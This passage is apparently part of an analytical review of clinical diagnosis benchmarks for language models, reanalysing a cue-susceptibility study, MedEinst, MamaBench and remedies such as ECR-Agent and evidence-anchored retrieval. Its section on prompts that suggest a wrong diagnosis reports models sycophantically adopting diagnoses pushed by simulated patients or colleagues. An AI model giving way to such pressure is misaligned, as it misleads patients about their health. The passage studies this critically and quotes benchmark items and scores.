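The overall rate is the same for all three. Chen and colleagues report trap rates overall and by disease, but not by direction, although MedEinst's 5,383 pairs probably include many in each direction. They could sort the pairs by which disease is more common in real patients and compare the trap rates of the two groups, using the answers they already have.

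## Paired tests in which the base rate is the right guide

If models rely too heavily on base rates, they should do well when the common disease is the right answer and one unusual detail suggests another. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 study by Nadkarni and Omar from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tests this with pairs of cases that differ by a single suggestive detail, which should not change the correct diagnosis. In the main comparison, most models nearly always stopped diagnosing the common disease when the detail was added.

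### One added detail

Nadkarni and Omar wrote 100 "case families" about everyday complaints such as chest pain, headache and fatigue. In the plain version of each case, the most probable diagnosis is a common disease. The cued version adds one detail about travel, exposure, occupation or family history that suggests a lure, a plausible diagnosis that they judge to be less probable. Both versions offer the same four options (the common disease, the lure and two other plausible diseases), so the lure's presence among them can't explain why a model picks it more often in the cued version.

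Nadkarni and Omar tested 22 models in June 2026. Twenty formed a general panel, and three of the strongest models then available (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) formed a frontier panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both. The basic instruction was to give the single most probable diagnosis. Each model was given every version with the options in four different orders. Many of the models have no reasoning mode, so Nadkarni and Omar switched it off in the others to test all of them under the same conditions.

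For comparison, 47 clinicians, eight of them medical students, each answered 24 cases from 21 of the families. Half of these cases contained the cue.

| 21 shared families | Lure, plain version | Lure, cued version | Correct, plain version | Correct, cued version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| 20-model panel | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

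Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. The models' rates ranged from 53.6% of cued answers for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B. The effect is too large to be noise or a reaction to new wording, since paraphrasing exam questions changed at most about 14% of answers in tests by Yang and colleagues.

The clinicians are a less reliable benchmark than the table suggests. They answered quickly, taking a median of 7 seconds when they answered plain cases correctly and 12 seconds when they chose the lure in cued cases. Their results also varied greatly between groups. The 12 family doctors chose the lure in 4.9% of cued cases, while the 26 American participants did so in 40.7%. These groups are small, and Nadkarni and Omar warn that differences in recruitment may explain the gaps. Even so, another 47 clinicians could easily have produced a different average.

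### The other 79 families

Across all 100 families, the frontier models chose the lure in 50.7% of cued answers. This looks close to the 59.4% for the 21 shared families, but it hides a large difference. Every family contributed the same number of answers, so the rate for the remaining 79 follows from the two published ones:

rate for the other 79 = (100 × rate for all − 21 × rate for the 21) / 79

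| Three frontier models | 21 shared families | Other 79 families |
|---|---|---|
| Lure, plain version | 0.1% | 28.6% |
| Lure, cued version | 59.4% | 48.4% |
| Correct, plain version | 99.1% | 56.2% |
| Correct, cued version | 39.0% | 46.2% |

The cue raised the lure rate by about 20 points in the other 79 families, compared with 59 points in the 21 that the clinicians also saw. The 20-model panel chose the lure in 49.7% of cued answers in those 79 families, so the frontier models' advantage comes almost entirely from the 21 shared ones.

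The frontier models also disagreed with the answer key in 44% of the plain cases in these 79 families. The models may tend to choose the less common disease even without an added detail, or some of the keys may be doubtful. The clinicians never saw these cases, so their answers can't show which explanation is right.

### Telling the model what to weigh

Nadkarni and Omar repeated the test on all 100 families with two other instructions. One was to put base rates and the whole presentation first, and to treat vivid details as non-decisive "unless they materially change the probability". The other was to act as a risk-averse clinician and give substantial weight to anything that made a rare, serious disease plausible.

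| Three frontier models, all 100 families | Lure, plain version | Lure, cued version | Correct, cued version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Respect base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Avoid missing serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

The first instruction halved the lure rate in cued cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an accuracy of about 75% whether or not the case contained the cue. The models must therefore have had much of the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it under the basic instruction.

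But this instruction nearly reveals what is being tested, because its examples of vivid details (travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation) are the kinds of detail that the cued versions add. A model could follow it by ignoring such details altogether. The study would not penalise this, because the added detail never changes the correct answer, but it would be a serious fault with real patients. Asiedu et al., in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, found that models identify these diseases better when the prompt includes details such as location and risk factors.

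A fairer test of the instruction would also include pairs where the detail does change the answer. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) contains a small set of 123 pairs of medical questions. The edit leaves the best answer the same in some pairs and changes it in others, for example because a new location makes a different disease most likely.

The instruction about serious disease changes the task because it leaves out the words "most probable" and directs the model to avoid missing dangerous conditions. A model that picks the lure is largely following that instruction, so 73.5% is not an error rate.

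### Fever after a trip to Nigeria

Nadkarni and Omar illustrate their method with a 22-year-old man who has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days. The keyed diagnosis is an upper respiratory tract infection. The cued version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which makes malaria the lure. The keyed diagnosis stays the same because, in their view, malaria is still "far less probable than a common viral illness".

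The trip changes the base rate for malaria as well as bringing the disease to mind. Hardly any young men with a fever and a cough have malaria in a country like the United States, but this man belongs to the much smaller population of people with a fever who have just been in West Africa. Nic Fhogartaigh, Hughes and colleagues report figures for a similar group in *Falciparum malaria as a cause of fever in adult travellers*. At a London walk-in clinic for returned travellers, 291 of 1,497 patients with a fever or a history of fever after visiting sub-Saharan Africa, excluding South Africa, had malaria (19.4%), compared with 2.3% of those returning from the Indian subcontinent or Southeast Asia.

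One could also keep the original base rate and treat the trip as a finding with a very high likelihood ratio. This gives the same result, as long as one counts the trip only once. Either way, the trip raises the probability of malaria from almost nothing to about one in five.

Malaria could be the most probable diagnosis even though four out of five of the London travellers had something else, because those other cases are divided among many diseases and malaria only has to be more common than any one of them. The answer key is right only if respiratory infections alone outnumber malaria in patients like this man.

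*Fever in returned travelers* (2007) reports that 21% of 6,957 patients with fever had malaria and 14% had a respiratory illness. The patients attended clinics in GeoSentinel, an international network that monitors travellers' illnesses. As a rough comparison, if 14% of the London travellers also had a respiratory illness, malaria would be the more probable diagnosis before considering the cough, at 19.4% against 14%. Respiratory infection would become more probable if a cough were more than 1.4 times as common in respiratory infections as in malaria, which seems likely. However, the 14% covers travellers from all regions and includes respiratory illnesses other than the keyed diagnosis.

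Other figures point in both directions:

- **For malaria.** *P. falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, is common in West Africa. In *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*, malaria accounted for 69% of the febrile or systemic illnesses that GeoSentinel clinics diagnosed in travellers from that region. In *Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department*, 38 patients who had been in sub-Saharan Africa had malaria and 10 had influenza.
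- **For a viral infection.** At American GeoSentinel clinics, according to *Travel-Related Diagnoses Among U.S. Nonmigrant Travelers or Migrants*, "viral syndrome" made up 29% of febrile diagnoses and malaria 21%, though these travellers had been all over the world. Clinics may also miss viral infections. *Serologic Analysis of Returned Travelers with Fever, Sweden* reports that blood tests revealed influenza as the major cause among fevers that doctors had left unexplained.

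GeoSentinel's American report counts respiratory illnesses separately from febrile ones. If the African figures do the same, 69% is too high for a man with a cough. People with mild colds also rarely visit a travel clinic, so clinic figures probably overstate how often malaria causes a traveller's fever. On balance the answer key is defensible, mainly because of the cough, but "far less probable" is an exaggeration. One more fact, such as whether the man took his malaria tablets, could greatly change the probability of malaria.

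### How Nadkarni and Omar defend the key

They offer three arguments for their answer keys. First, practising physicians on the study team checked every case against prevalence data and clinical guidelines, and revised or removed any in which the cue could plausibly make the lure correct. Second, the 47 independent clinicians chose the keyed diagnosis in 86.3% of plain cases. Third, each comparison uses the same case with and without the cue, so the result "does not depend on the absolute prevalence of any diagnosis".

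The second argument strongly supports the keys only for the plain versions, where no patient has been to Nigeria. In the cued versions, the clinicians chose the key in 54.6% of answers, about twice as often as the lure, which still favours the keys overall but much less firmly. They recorded "judged most probable" as the reason for 52 of their 157 lure choices, and some of these may have been sound judgments about cases with a weak key.

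The third argument is correct about how far the answers move, but whether the movement is a mistake depends on how common each disease is once the cue is known. A trip that raises the probability of malaria to 20% ought to shift a diagnostician's opinion considerably, but a single choice among four options can't show a partial shift. A model that puts malaria at 45% and a viral infection at 50% passes, and one that reverses the figures fails, although the two hardly differ. Asking models for a probability for each option would show how far they overshoot. A few weak answer keys could explain part of the result, but not all of it, because lure rates are near 90%.

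### The most probable disease and the first one to rule out

Whatever the most probable diagnosis is, the man back from Nigeria needs a malaria test straight away. *False-Positive Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Test Likely Due to African Tick Bite Fever* describes ruling out malaria within two hours of the patient's arrival as the standard of care. Malaria caused four of the 12 deaths among the febrile patients in *Fever in returned travelers*. It can also worsen quickly, and it can look mild at first. Nic Fhogartaigh and colleagues found that the parasite count rose during the first 24 hours in 28% of cases, and that fewer than half of the patients with malaria had a fever when they arrived.

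Whether to test depends on the consequences as well as the probability. In its simplest form, a test is worth doing when

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the disease, H the harm that early detection would prevent and C the cost of the test. At the London clinic's 19.4%, the harm has to be only about five times the cost. For travellers from the Indian subcontinent or Southeast Asia, at 2.3%, it has to be about 44 times the cost. A blood test for a disease that can kill within days easily meets both conditions. A disease can therefore be the first one to rule out while being nowhere near the most probable.

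The evidence is mostly against the idea that the models chose the lure because they were answering the question about urgency. Nadkarni and Omar searched samples of 500 explanations for set words and phrases. Under the basic instruction, 59.4% of the explanations for cued cases mentioned the cue, but only 2.6% used the language of risk. Under the instruction to avoid missing serious disease, 31.4% used it. The clinicians gave "ruling out a serious diagnosis" as their reason for only 2 of their 157 lure choices. Neither the models nor the clinicians usually presented the lure as a precaution, although a word search is crude and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

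A benchmark could include separate questions for each case about which disease is most probable and which one the doctor should rule out first. For this patient, the right answers would be "viral infection" to the first and "malaria" to the second. The study currently gives full marks to a model that answers "viral infection", even if it would recommend sending him home without a blood test.

### Opposite errors in the same model

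GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested in both the cue study and MamaBench, where the diagnosis should change. In the cue study, GPT-5.4 chose the lure in 92.5% of cued answers on the shared families and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 93.3%. On MamaBench, Adewuyi and colleagues found that each model failed about a quarter of the altered cases whose base case it had diagnosed correctly. The same models therefore changed diagnoses they should have kept, and often missed the new diagnosis when a change was correct. In one of the tests by Kesmen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also did worse on rare diseases than on common ones, as if it relied too much on base rates.

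These results are consistent if a model gives some evidence more weight than other evidence. It may overvalue details it has often seen next to the name of one disease, such as Nigeria with malaria, and undervalue less conspicuous ones, such as the day a newborn turned yellow.

Overvaluing family history could by itself produce both errors. Nadkarni and Omar use family history as a cue, and both versions of Case 100473, the MedEinst pair about the young man with chest pain, mention a relative's pneumothorax. A model that overvalues such details would choose the lure in the cue study and repeat "pneumothorax" in MedEinst. Nadkarni and Omar would count the first answer as neglect of the base rate, while Chen and colleagues would attribute the second to excessive reliance on it.

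Models may also treat the cases as exam questions, in which a detail like a trip to Nigeria is usually included on purpose. A short vignette with one odd detail and four options that include malaria looks like such a question. MedEinst's cases are long forms that record even the absence of travel, so no line seems chosen for a purpose. One could test this explanation by putting the trip to Nigeria on one line of such a form and seeing whether the lure rate falls.

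Difficulty with the arithmetic is a less likely explanation. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a much older model, calculated the probability of disease after a screening test with 93% to 94% accuracy, whether the disease was common or rare. A vignette doesn't state the prevalence, so a model has to take it into account without being prompted.

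The scores from the three tests can't be compared directly:

| | Cue study | MedEinst | MamaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Adds one detail | Replaces one finding | Changes one or more findings |
| Correct response | Keep the diagnosis | Change it | Change it |
| Form of answer | One of four options, including the lure | A diagnosis, after written reasoning | Free text, graded by a model |
| Source of the altered key | Physicians on the study team | Competing disease, approved by at least two of three models | Clinicians who wrote the case |
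| Leading models tested | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The frontier models' lure rate of 59.4% is close to GPT-5's trap rate of 51.9% on MedEinst, but the two rates can't be meaningfully compared, because no model took both tests and only one test named the tempting wrong answer. A proper comparison of the two errors would require testing the same models on both kinds of edit to the same base cases, in one format, ideally within the crossed design of prevalence and evidence.

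### Prompts that suggest a wrong diagnosis

The cue study's answer keys are open to dispute because a trip to Nigeria is real evidence. Other researchers add sentences that carry little or no information about the patient, so that a changed diagnosis is easier to call an error. Schmidgall and colleagues did this in 2024 with 1,273 exam questions and seven sentences, each modeled on a bias known to affect doctors and naming a wrong answer. Accuracy fell most, by an average of 24.9%, when the added sentence said that most of the model's colleagues believed the wrong answer. A reminder of a recent similar patient lowered accuracy by 12.9%. Warning the models about the bias recovered only part of the loss.

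Later models differ widely in how they handle the same sentences. *HALF* (2025) reports that o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, lost an average of only 1.9 points. When the prompt named an incorrect disease as the one doctors diagnose most often, DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points and GPT-4.1 lost 9. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) also reports only small effects, in a system where several models discuss a case. Accuracy was 50% without a bias prompt and between 46% and 50% with the bias prompts for which it gives results. All the reported percentages are even, which would fit a test of 50 cases. In a test of that size, a four-point fall would be two cases.

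Reasoning may protect a model from being misled. When Zuo and colleagues had a simulated patient argue for a wrong diagnosis, neither cautionary prompts nor a lower temperature reliably helped. But passing the finished conversations to o1-mini, a reasoning model, raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for most of the models that had conducted them. Part of that gain may reflect o1-mini's greater ability. Even so, the gain is a reason to suspect that Nadkarni and Omar would have found lower lure rates with reasoning switched on.

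*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, also with reasoning off. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. A history of dismissal might be weak evidence of an unusual illness, but it is much weaker evidence than a trip to a country with malaria would be for malaria.

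Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best at resisting a diagnosis suggested by the patient. They adopted a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively, and an invented disease in 0% and 2.8%. But a model can give up its diagnosis without accepting the patient's. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. A changed answer may therefore show only that the model gave in to the patient, so a cue study needs a control, such as an added detail that points to none of the options.

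*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy more when the prompt attributed it to a specialist, to 35.5% across five models. Some deference is reasonable here, because a specialist's opinion is normally good evidence.

*When conviction outpaces evidence* separates the effect of evidence from that of insistence more cleanly, using simulated conversations with adults who suspect they have ADHD. In one version of each conversation, the patient gives more clinical information as it goes on, and in the other the patient only becomes more certain. Three models went beyond what the evidence supported in 9.6% of responses in the first version and 22.2% in the second.

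## What models have scored and what lowers their trap rates

Nobody has published MedEinst or MamaBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues presented MedEinst in July 2026, but most of the models they tested date from 2025. MamaBench appeared the same month, with scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newest result on either benchmark, from November 2026, is for MamaReason, a model that HelpMum Africa adapted from Gemma 4 31B.

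### MedEinst

The table lists 16 of the 18 systems Chen and colleagues tested. They report the first three scores, and the any-error trap rate can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Persistence trap rate | Any-error trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 73.9% |
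| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 70.6% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 70.5% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7% | 6.2% | 54.2% | 77.7% |
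| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 6.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 81.7% |
| *Agent systems built on Qwen3-32B* | | | | |
| DyLAN | 32.1% | 8.1% | 41.7% | 74.7% |
| MDAgent | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% | 65.2% |
| ECR-Agent | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 65.2% |

Every system got both cases right in fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Medical training did not help much, since MedGemma 27B, the medical model with the highest robust accuracy, scored about the same as general models of similar size.

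In MDAgent and DyLAN, several copies of a model discuss each case. In Chen and colleagues' tests, both systems repeated the old diagnosis slightly less often than Qwen3-32B did alone, but they got far fewer base cases right. The discussion seems to have made the model worse at diagnosis in general. Chen and colleagues argue instead that discussion amplifies bias, because the copies make the same initial error and reinforce it in each other, but their figures don't show this.

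### Do stronger models fall into the trap more often?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models with higher baseline accuracy are more prone to the trap, a pattern they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". Their main evidence is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest baseline accuracies of the plain models and persistence trap rates above 50%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower accuracy and a rate of 43.0%. But when third diagnoses also count as failures, GPT-5's trap rate is within half a percentage point of Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher trap rate than both on either measure.

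Across the 15 models without an agent system, baseline accuracy has a correlation of 0.49 with the persistence trap rate and −0.42 with the any-error trap rate. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models, and the negative one becomes 0.36 without the three weakest medical models. The table is therefore compatible with stronger models being somewhat more prone to the trap, somewhat less prone, or no different.

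Comparing models of different sizes from one family removes some of the other differences between them. Qwen3-14B repeated the old diagnosis in 54.2% of the pairs whose base case it got right, and the much larger Qwen3-235B did so in 43.3%. For Lingshu, this rate rose from 36.7% at 7 billion parameters to 54.2% at 32 billion. Its any-error trap rate hardly changed, so the larger model made mistakes on the altered cases about as often, but more of them were the old diagnosis. One would expect this of a model that has learned which diseases resemble each other.

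On MamaBench, stronger models clearly did better. Adewuyi and colleagues report percentages, from which one can recover the number of pairs:

| | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Any-error trap rate | Only base case right (of 217 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% | 60 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% | 55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% | 43 |
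| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% | 46 |
| GPT-4o, plain look-up | 77.4% | 46.5% | 39.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, evidence-anchored retrieval | 77.0% | 49.3% | 35.9% | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, evidence-anchored retrieval | 81.6% | 65.0% | 20.3% | 36 |
| MamaReason, reasoning first | 82.9% | 63.6% | 23.3% | 42 |

Among the five models that worked alone, the correlation between baseline accuracy and the any-error trap rate is −0.89, though five models is a very small sample. GPT-5.4 has the same baseline accuracy as GPT-4o with plain look-up, but it got only the base case right in 24 fewer pairs. Newer models seem to have improved on the altered cases in particular.

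The benchmarks' results may differ because medical knowledge can help less on MedEinst. Its edits change one line, its patients come from a population with invented base rates, and most of the models have baseline accuracies within 15 points of each other. MamaBench's clinicians often changed several findings, so a model that knows more medicine has more evidence it can use.

A third benchmark supports the view that persistence declines as models improve. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models whether a drug was safe for a particular patient, then changed a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. When a rule stops applying, a model has to withdraw a familiar warning, which is much like dropping a familiar diagnosis. Models often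 acknowledged the new detail in their explanations but kept the warning.

Seven of the 28 models were proprietary, and they ranked in the same order on ordinary questions as on questions that required withdrawing a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on both (60.6% and 27.9%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest (87.7% and 77.9%). If knowing more about drug risks made models more likely to keep warnings they should withdraw, the second ranking should have been reversed. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of the 89 linked pairs.

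The models of late 2026 have scores on other clinical tests, which don't use paired cases. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has a model question a patient, order tests and make a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly and GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, compared with 82.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On *TeleMedBench* (2026), which simulates online consultations, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate at 23.4%, and no model scored above 43.2% on clinical decisions. If the MamaBench pattern holds, these models should have lower trap rates than the models in the tables, but that still has to be tested.

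### Findings missed, underweighted or explained away

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify reasoning errors as findings missed, underweighted or explained away. Human experts who checked a subset agreed closely with its grading (Cohen's kappa above 0.8).

Adewuyi and colleagues sorted 113 failures in a similar way and found a different mix. About 55 missed critical information, 36 showed too little analysis, 12 contained a factual mistake and 10 involved overthinking. They do not say who classified the failures or how well reviewers agreed.

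A later review suggests that agreement may be poor. For *MamaReason*, Adewuyi and colleagues asked two clinicians to look for such faults in the same 35 cases:

| | Flagged by clinician 1 | Flagged by clinician 2 | Flagged by both | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |

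The clinicians agreed about underthinking and missed information no more often than chance would predict. But kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is unstable when a fault is rare, and the clinicians had a harder task than the MedEinst experts, who knew exactly which finding mattered. "Overthinking" was also defined differently here, as going over the same candidate diagnoses at least three times without adding anything.

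It is easy to check whether a text mentions an old blood clot, so the share of MedEinst errors in which the finding never appears is probably reliable. Deciding whether a model underweighted a finding or explained it away takes judgment, so a remedy aimed at one of these faults may target a category that two doctors would assign to different cases.

### How ECR-Agent works

Chen and colleagues designed ECR-Agent, short for Evidence-based Causal Reasoning Agent, to counter all three faults. It runs on Qwen3-32B and takes each case through five steps:

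1. **Separate hunches from findings.** The model names the five diagnoses that seem most likely. Separately, it lists the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. **Start a graph.** For each candidate disease, the system loads a stored diagram of the disease and its features. It keeps the features that closely match this patient's findings and drops the others.
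3. **Look for evidence.** It searches PubMed, an index of medical papers, and OpenTargets, a database about the biology of diseases. It wants features that separate the candidates, called pivots, as well as features typical of each. The model then marks which findings match or conflict with these features.
4. **Penalise what is missing.** For each candidate, the system asks what else the patient should have. If an expected finding is not on the list, it rereads the case. If the finding is still not there, the disease loses points.
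5. **Decide.** The model sees its original hunches, the graph, a score for each disease and some similar cases that it has solved before, and gives a final diagnosis.

The score for each disease is a weighted count:

score = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing findings

Chen and colleagues do not give the three weights, but their evidence table for Case 100473, the young man with chest pain, shows how the count works. With every weight set to 1, pulmonary embolism has four matches and scores 4. Pneumothorax has two matches, one conflict and one missing finding, and scores 0.

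Much of that lead comes from scoring errors. Sudden breathlessness is counted twice as a match for embolism and not at all for pneumothorax, which also causes it. The two penalties come from the audit log's bad arguments about the old clot and the missing scan. Without those penalties, and with one point for breathlessness for each disease, the score is 3 to 3.

A count also gives every match one point, however strongly it favours a disease. By the published figures, the old clot could favour embolism by as much as 225 to 1, while the affected relative favours pneumothorax by about 7 to 1. The formula doesn't account for how common a disease is. The final step can make up for some of this, because the model reads the evidence as well as the scores.

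### What the 853 stored cases contributed

The stored diagrams and solved cases come from MedEinst's own training pairs. Chen and colleagues took 853 cases, up to 20 for each disease, and had ECR-Agent diagnose them. Whenever ECR-Agent was wrong, GPT-5 compared its answer with the answer key and gave feedback, for up to three rounds. If ECR-Agent reached the diagnosis in the key, the system saved its reasoning as an example and merged its graph into the diagram for that disease. The system discarded cases that ECR-Agent still got wrong after three rounds.

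These cases came from the same pipeline as the test pairs, and the other systems in the table had no such practice. An ablation, which tested the system with part of it removed, gives a rough estimate of how much the practice helped. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Persistence trap rate | Any-error trap rate | Third diagnosis after a correct base case |
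|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 70.5% | 27.1% |
| With the reasoning steps | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 64.1% | 25.7% |
| With the stored cases as well | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

The reasoning steps and the stored cases each account for about half of both the rise in baseline accuracy and the fall in the persistence trap rate. But adding the stored cases raised the any-error trap rate by about a point. ECR-Agent repeated the old diagnosis less often with them, but it more often named a third disease, which was also wrong.

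The stored cases raised baseline accuracy by 14.0 points but robust accuracy by only 4.3, while the reasoning steps raised them by 15.2 and 8.1 points respectively. So the stored cases mainly helped ECR-Agent recognise DDXPlus patients, and did much less to help it notice what an edit had changed. The improvement in recognising patients is unsurprising, since a small system trained on DDXPlus can diagnose nearly all of them. However, the base cases that ECR-Agent newly got right were probably hard, and their altered versions may be hard too.

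The 8.1-point gain from the reasoning steps is the better evidence that the design itself works, though the system could search the medical literature and Qwen3-32B alone could not. Two further runs would separate the causes. One would give plain Qwen3-32B the most similar of the 853 solved cases, without any graph. The other would test ECR-Agent on MamaBench, where clinicians wrote the cases and practice on DDXPlus should help little.

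### Why near-identical cases fetch the same passages

MamaBench (Adewuyi and colleagues) tests a different remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of reference texts and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Here the texts were clinical guidelines and textbooks. The system converts the case and every passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to that of the case.

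Two cases that share most of their words have similar embeddings. The typical similarity within a MamaBench pair is about 0.94, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Searches about the baby with a tense abdomen and the baby with a soft one may therefore return the same passages on late first stools, and nothing about what a soft abdomen implies. Adewuyi and colleagues call this "retrieval stagnation".

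They respond with evidence-anchored retrieval, which has three stages. First, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, breaks the narrative into items, such as the patient's age, risk factors and signs of severity. The system then fetches five passages as usual and compares every item with them. If an item's similarity to every passage is below 0.6, the system runs a new search for it, of the form "How does a soft abdomen change the management of delayed first stool?" Finally, the model that makes the diagnosis receives up to eight passages, with written instructions to reach a diagnosis from the case before consulting them and to check that the diagnosis accounts for all the key findings.

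It is less clear that stagnation causes the trap. A similarity of 0.94 still allows a passage's score to differ by up to about 0.35 between the two cases, so the two searches could return different passages, and Adewuyi and colleagues do not report how much the results overlapped. Models that looked nothing up also failed on altered cases. A model also receives the altered case itself, whatever passages the search returns.

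### What the retrieval ablation shows

The ablation used GPT-4o. Its starting point was a plain search for five passages, whereas the plain look-up in the main results fetched two, and the difference matters:

| GPT-4o with | Both cases right | Only base case right | Any-error trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | 101 | 67 | 39.9% |
| Five passages | 94 | 61 | 39.4% |
| Five passages, checked for uncovered items | 94 | 61 | 39.4% |
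| Five passages and the written instructions | 101 | 62 | 38.0% |
| Full system | 107 | 60 | 35.9% |

Fetching five passages instead of two lowered GPT-4o's score by seven pairs, perhaps because the extra text was a distraction. The written instructions reversed that loss. The full system then gained six more pairs, which is its whole advantage over the simplest version, although the ablation suggests an advantage of 13. Checking for uncovered items without searching for them had almost no effect, as one would expect, because the model still received the same passages.

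Adewuyi and colleagues derived the instructions from the 113 failures they had sorted. If those were failures on MamaBench, as the term "baseline failures" suggests, they wrote the instructions knowing how models go wrong on the same test, which weakens the instructions as evidence. One instruction is to match the diagnosis to a specific level of severity. Following it would help with a grader that rejects answers lacking an important qualifier, whether or not the model was fixated on anything.

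The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more encouraging. Claude got only the base case right in 36 pairs, down from 46, while its baseline accuracy hardly changed, so the lower trap rate reflects fewer failures on altered cases. But a change of ten pairs could be chance. Also, no one tested Claude with the instructions alone, so the searches may have contributed little.

In Adewuyi and colleagues' table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no reference texts got 132 pairs right, 25 more than GPT-4o with the full retrieval system. They conclude that retrieval quality is the main bottleneck, but this result suggests that the model is.

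### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers is a simpler remedy, and MamaReason gives the best evidence for it. When Adewuyi and colleagues had a model reason and made sure that it finished, it got 30 pairs fully right that it had not when answering directly, and it lost 8 that it had. The gain of 10.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), although the model was also allowed much longer outputs when it reasoned.

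Reasoning corrected 14 of the 48 pairs in which the direct answer had been right only for the base case, and left the other 34 unchanged. It also corrected 13 of the 31 pairs in which the direct answer had been right only for the altered case. Reasoning therefore fixed errors on base cases at least as readily as errors on altered ones, which fits a general improvement in diagnosis better than a specific reduction in fixation.

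MamaReason also received extra medical training, first on about 10,000 worked answers and then on 1,000 vignettes with rewards for good diagnoses. The second stage added only six fully correct pairs. Adewuyi and colleagues give no score for Gemma 4 31B before this training, so the overall effect of both stages is unknown.

### Editing the case while diagnosing it

In March 2026, You and colleagues turned the paired test into a method of diagnosis. One copy of a model decides which medical specialists a case needs, and other copies play those specialists. Each picks out the findings behind its diagnosis and then rewrites the case, for example by removing a finding, negating it, making it milder or replacing it. The system compares how probable the model considers the diagnosis before and after:

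counterfactual probability gap = P(diagnosis | original case) − P(diagnosis | edited case)

A large gap means the diagnosis depends heavily on the finding. A gap near zero is reason to doubt that the finding supports the diagnosis. The specialists discuss these results for several rounds, and another copy acts as judge if they still disagree.

The method raised average accuracy for all seven models tested on three sets of unpaired cases. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, averaging 39.0%, 13.2 points higher than with plain step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 mini reached 62.1%. The gains were generally smaller for models that already did well with simple prompts.

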